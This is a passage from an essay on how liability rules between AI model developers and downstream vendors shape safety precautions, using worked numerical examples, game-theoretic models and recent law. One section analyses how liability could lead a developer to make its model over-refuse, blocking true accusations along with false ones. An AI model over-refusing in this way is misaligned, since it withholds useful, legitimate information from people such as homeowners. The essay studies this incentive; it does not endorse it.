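An equal split of liability achieves this. Once the vendor has a checker, training cuts the developer's half of the harm from 10 to 5, so it is worth the 4 it costs. Once the developer has done the training, the checker cuts the vendor's half from 25 to 5, so it is worth the 15 it costs. If the vendor bore 80% of the liability and the developer 20%, training would save the developer only 2, so the developer would skip it and the total would return to 35.

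More generally, if the developer bears a share s of the harm, it acts alongside the vendor when 10s is more than 4, and the vendor acts alongside the developer when 40(1 − s) is more than 15. Both conditions hold only if the developer's share is between 40% and 62.5%. A legislature that wanted to fix the shares in advance would therefore need to know roughly what each precaution costs and achieves.

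Sometimes no split of liability leads both companies to take worthwhile precautions. If the training cost 7 instead of 4, it would still be worthwhile, because the total with both precautions would be 32. But the developer would act only if its share were above 70%, and the vendor would stop checking once the developer's share passed 62.5%. This happens because each company pays the full cost of its own precaution but shares the savings with the other.

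A negligence rule can avoid this problem by making a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the developer skipped the training while the vendor ran its checker, the developer would owe the remaining harm of 20, so it would rather spend 7 on the training. The vendor would likewise rather spend 15 on its checker than owe 50. Both companies take precautions, but nobody compensates the roofers for the last 10 of harm. The court also has to work out which precautions were reasonable, a task the cheapest-preventer test was meant to avoid.

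Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) identifies another weakness of negligence rules. A company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to consider that harm when deciding how much of the activity to engage in. The directory might check its answers properly and still offer the assistant on pages where even checked answers do more harm than good. Strict liability would make the directory take that harm into account.

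### Can the companies settle it between themselves?

The vendor could also pay the developer to do the training. If only the vendor is liable, the training would save the vendor 10 and cost the developer 4, so both would gain at any price between 4 and 10. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model of one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. If a regulator merely divides an existing liability between the provider and the firms, they invest as much in safety as before, and the provider recovers its new costs through higher access fees. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also expect developers and deployers to share such risks by contract, since both are usually corporations (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*).

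Tsoy's result assumes that the developer and each firm bargain over the firm's safety effort as well as the fee. A ten-person vendor that accepts standard terms online doesn't bargain over either, and it can't easily verify that the developer has done the extra training. Training helps all of the developer's customers, and Tsoy finds that together they may be willing to pay for more of it than the developer supplies. Because each customer negotiates its own fee, the developer doesn't receive the full value of its training and may do too little of it.

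### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A company may also do less because it knows a rule will force another company to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this effect under minimum safety standards. Their model doesn't include lawsuits, but a negligence rule is similar because a company that meets the standard of care avoids liability.

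The players are a regulator, a developer that makes a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it, like the directory's vendor. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to share the product's revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to a safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level β₁, and the firms divide the revenue.

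Either firm can refuse to take part, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. If they share revenue equally, their profits are

developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Each firm maximises its own profit, and the developer anticipates how the specialist will respond. Keeping the equal split throughout gives these results:

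| Rule | Developer builds to | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1, specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue. With a floor of 0.49, the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it starts from zero, so the developer can save its entire investment and lose the revenue on only 0.01 of safety. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule, and the specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit.

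The loss can be larger. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor, so a floor of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. A floor at or above the level the firms would have reached without it cannot backfire. The researchers also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist backfired there too.

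In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will inspect the ingredients.

Floors for both firms work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. The firms couldn't achieve this with a promise alone. If the developer voluntarily built to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns with no rule. The floors prevent the specialist from stopping early. A strict floor on the specialist alone also brings safety to 1, but the developer takes all the profit, so developers may have a financial reason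 to support rules that apply only to their customers.

These results depend on safety increasing revenue. That is plausible for errors that customers notice, such as wrong opening hours, but less so for false accusations, because the homeowner believes them and the roofer isn't a customer. If safety brought in no revenue, neither firm would invest without a rule, so a weak floor couldn't reduce their investment. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation. Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether to use liability, audits or taxes.

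Tsoy's model produces no backfiring because each downstream firm aims for a particular level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone. A floor below that level therefore changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the unregulated specialist adds the same amount regardless of what it receives. The directory's vendor is probably between these two cases. Its checker catches a share of the errors that reach it, so more would get through if the developer did less, but the vendor could buy a better checker in response. Neither paper tests its theoretical predictions on real companies.

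### When the vendor cannot pay

The law can make one company solely liable, give each company a fixed share of the liability, or let the victim collect the full damages from any liable company. The EU's new product liability rules use the third option, called *joint and several liability*. The company that pays the victim can then recover the other liable companies' shares.

If every company can pay, equal shares and joint liability with equal recovery give the developer and the vendor the same incentives. The difference appears when one of them runs out of money. Return to the example in which training costs 4, and suppose the vendor can pay no more than 10 in damages:

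| Rule | Total cost if the vendor can pay in full | Total cost if it can pay only 10 | Harm compensated if it can pay only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vendor liable | 35 | 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Only the developer liable | 54 | 54 | 50 of 50 |
| Equal fixed shares | 29 | 54 | 35 of 50 |
| Joint liability, equal recovery | 29 | 54 | 50 of 50 |

Making only the vendor liable is the better of the two single-company rules when the vendor can cover the damages, but the worst of all the rules when it can't. The vendor would then pay 10 with or without the checker, so it doesn't spend 15 on it. The developer isn't liable, so it has no reason to act either. Under the other rules, the developer still trains the model, but the vendor still doesn't use the checker.

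Joint liability gives the developer a much stronger reason to solve that problem. If it paid for the vendor's checker itself, its net saving would be 5 under fixed shares and 20 under joint liability. It might instead require vendors to show that they have one. The disadvantage is that a developer could refuse to serve small vendors. Nguyen and colleagues, who support joint liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly, accept that it may burden smaller firms and slow innovation.

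Their argument rests on an experiment with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each judged two of four imaginary cases, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% of them put some blame on the AI in at least one case. After learning that an AI can't legally be at fault, they divided the blame again. In 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received more blame than before. The figure was 27% after the researchers adjusted for the fact that removing the AI raises everyone else's share.

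This matters if each company pays only the share of fault that a jury assigns it. When jurors shift blame from the AI to a user with little money, the victim receives less compensation. Joint liability would let the victim collect that share from the company, but it wouldn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim. Jurors in the experiment also weren't asked to divide fault between a developer and a vendor.

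Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of a problem some people worry about under joint liability, that jurors would assign a rich but innocent company 1% of the fault so that it has to pay everything. Explaining the rule increased the share of verdicts that held the company liable by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5.

American states have chosen different rules. Nevada and Oregon generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share but keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution. Colorado's 2024 AI law provided for joint and several liability, but the law that replaces it uses comparative fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new rule covers discrimination claims about automated decisions, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as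 intended (Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*). The law also voids contracts that make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state finishes its detailed rules by then. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act, Publishes Draft Rules* (2026) describes the drafts.

Colorado also dropped the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that companies may adopt these measures anyway because of the liability rules. A similar rule for defamation would give the directory's vendor a reason to keep records of its checks, since it could use them to argue for a smaller share of the liability.

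### Insurance and shared funds

Compulsory insurance could cover damages that vendors can't afford, without making the developer pay them. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to insure themselves or post a bond before certification. In the example with equal shares, if the developer has trained the model, an insurer would expect to pay 25 a year for a vendor without a checker and 5 for a vendor with one. If premiums reflected this difference, a checker that costs 15 would save the vendor 20 in premiums. If the insurer couldn't tell good checks from bad ones, it would charge every vendor the same, and the vendor would again have no reason to check. None of these proposals draws on insurers' claims data, so it is unclear how well premiums could reward careful vendors.

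*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) looks at industries with similar problems of proof. Nuclear operators in the United States contribute to a common insurance pool, and a tax on every vaccine dose pays for a fund that compensates people for injuries. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the roofer before anyone establishes whether the developer or the vendor made the mistake. But a flat charge on every answer would cost careful and careless companies the same, so the fund would compensate victims without encouraging prevention. Hilbert regards such funds as an addition to fault-based liability.

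### Liability that makes models refuse too much

A liable developer might also block true accusations along with false ones. In the earlier example, 40 of the directory's 1,000 answers contained an accusation, and 30 of those were true. Suppose each false accusation costs a roofer $10,000 and each true one saves a homeowner $5,000. Blocking all 40 would prevent $100,000 of harm and lose $150,000 of benefit. A developer that must pay for the harm and earns nothing from the benefit would still block them all.

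The vendor has a somewhat better reason to keep the true accusations, because homeowners may stop using an assistant that never warns them about anyone. A negligence rule would also help, because once the developer had taken the precautions a court considers reasonable, further blocking would not reduce its liability.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models an AI company and a doctor who may be liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. Liability meant to protect these patients can reduce their access to AI. In some cases, doctors use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high, because liability also changes how the company designs the tool. Increasing a vendor's liability might similarly change both the model it buys and how carefully it uses that model.

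Tsoy's model of safety investment assumes that more investment in safety never makes an AI model less useful, so his results can't settle the objection. Laufer and colleagues allow for a cost of combining safety with performance. The higher that cost, the less reason the two firms have to invest in performance when both must meet safety floors.

### Effort and harm that nobody sees

A court can't easily reward effort it can't observe. The roofer has no access to the developer's training records or the vendor's software, so he would struggle to prove what either should have done differently. Hilbert proposes that when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume the system was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The vendor would then have to produce the record of its address check, and the developer its tests on people with similar names. Both would have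 good reason to do this work and document it, though a small vendor that was careful but kept poor records might lose.

Hidden harm is a more serious problem, because liability encourages prevention only if victims make claims. In the original example with equal shares, both companies act only if victims recover more than 80% of the harm. If only one in a hundred victims found out and complained, as with the falsely accused people described earlier, the two companies would together expect to pay $1,000 a year for $100,000 of harm, and neither would spend $4,000 or $15,000 to prevent it. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding a hundred times the harm in each successful case, but they are unlikely to do so. A regulator that inspects precautions directly doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain, but it must measure those precautions accurately. Tsoy assumes it can, as do Laufer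 and colleagues.
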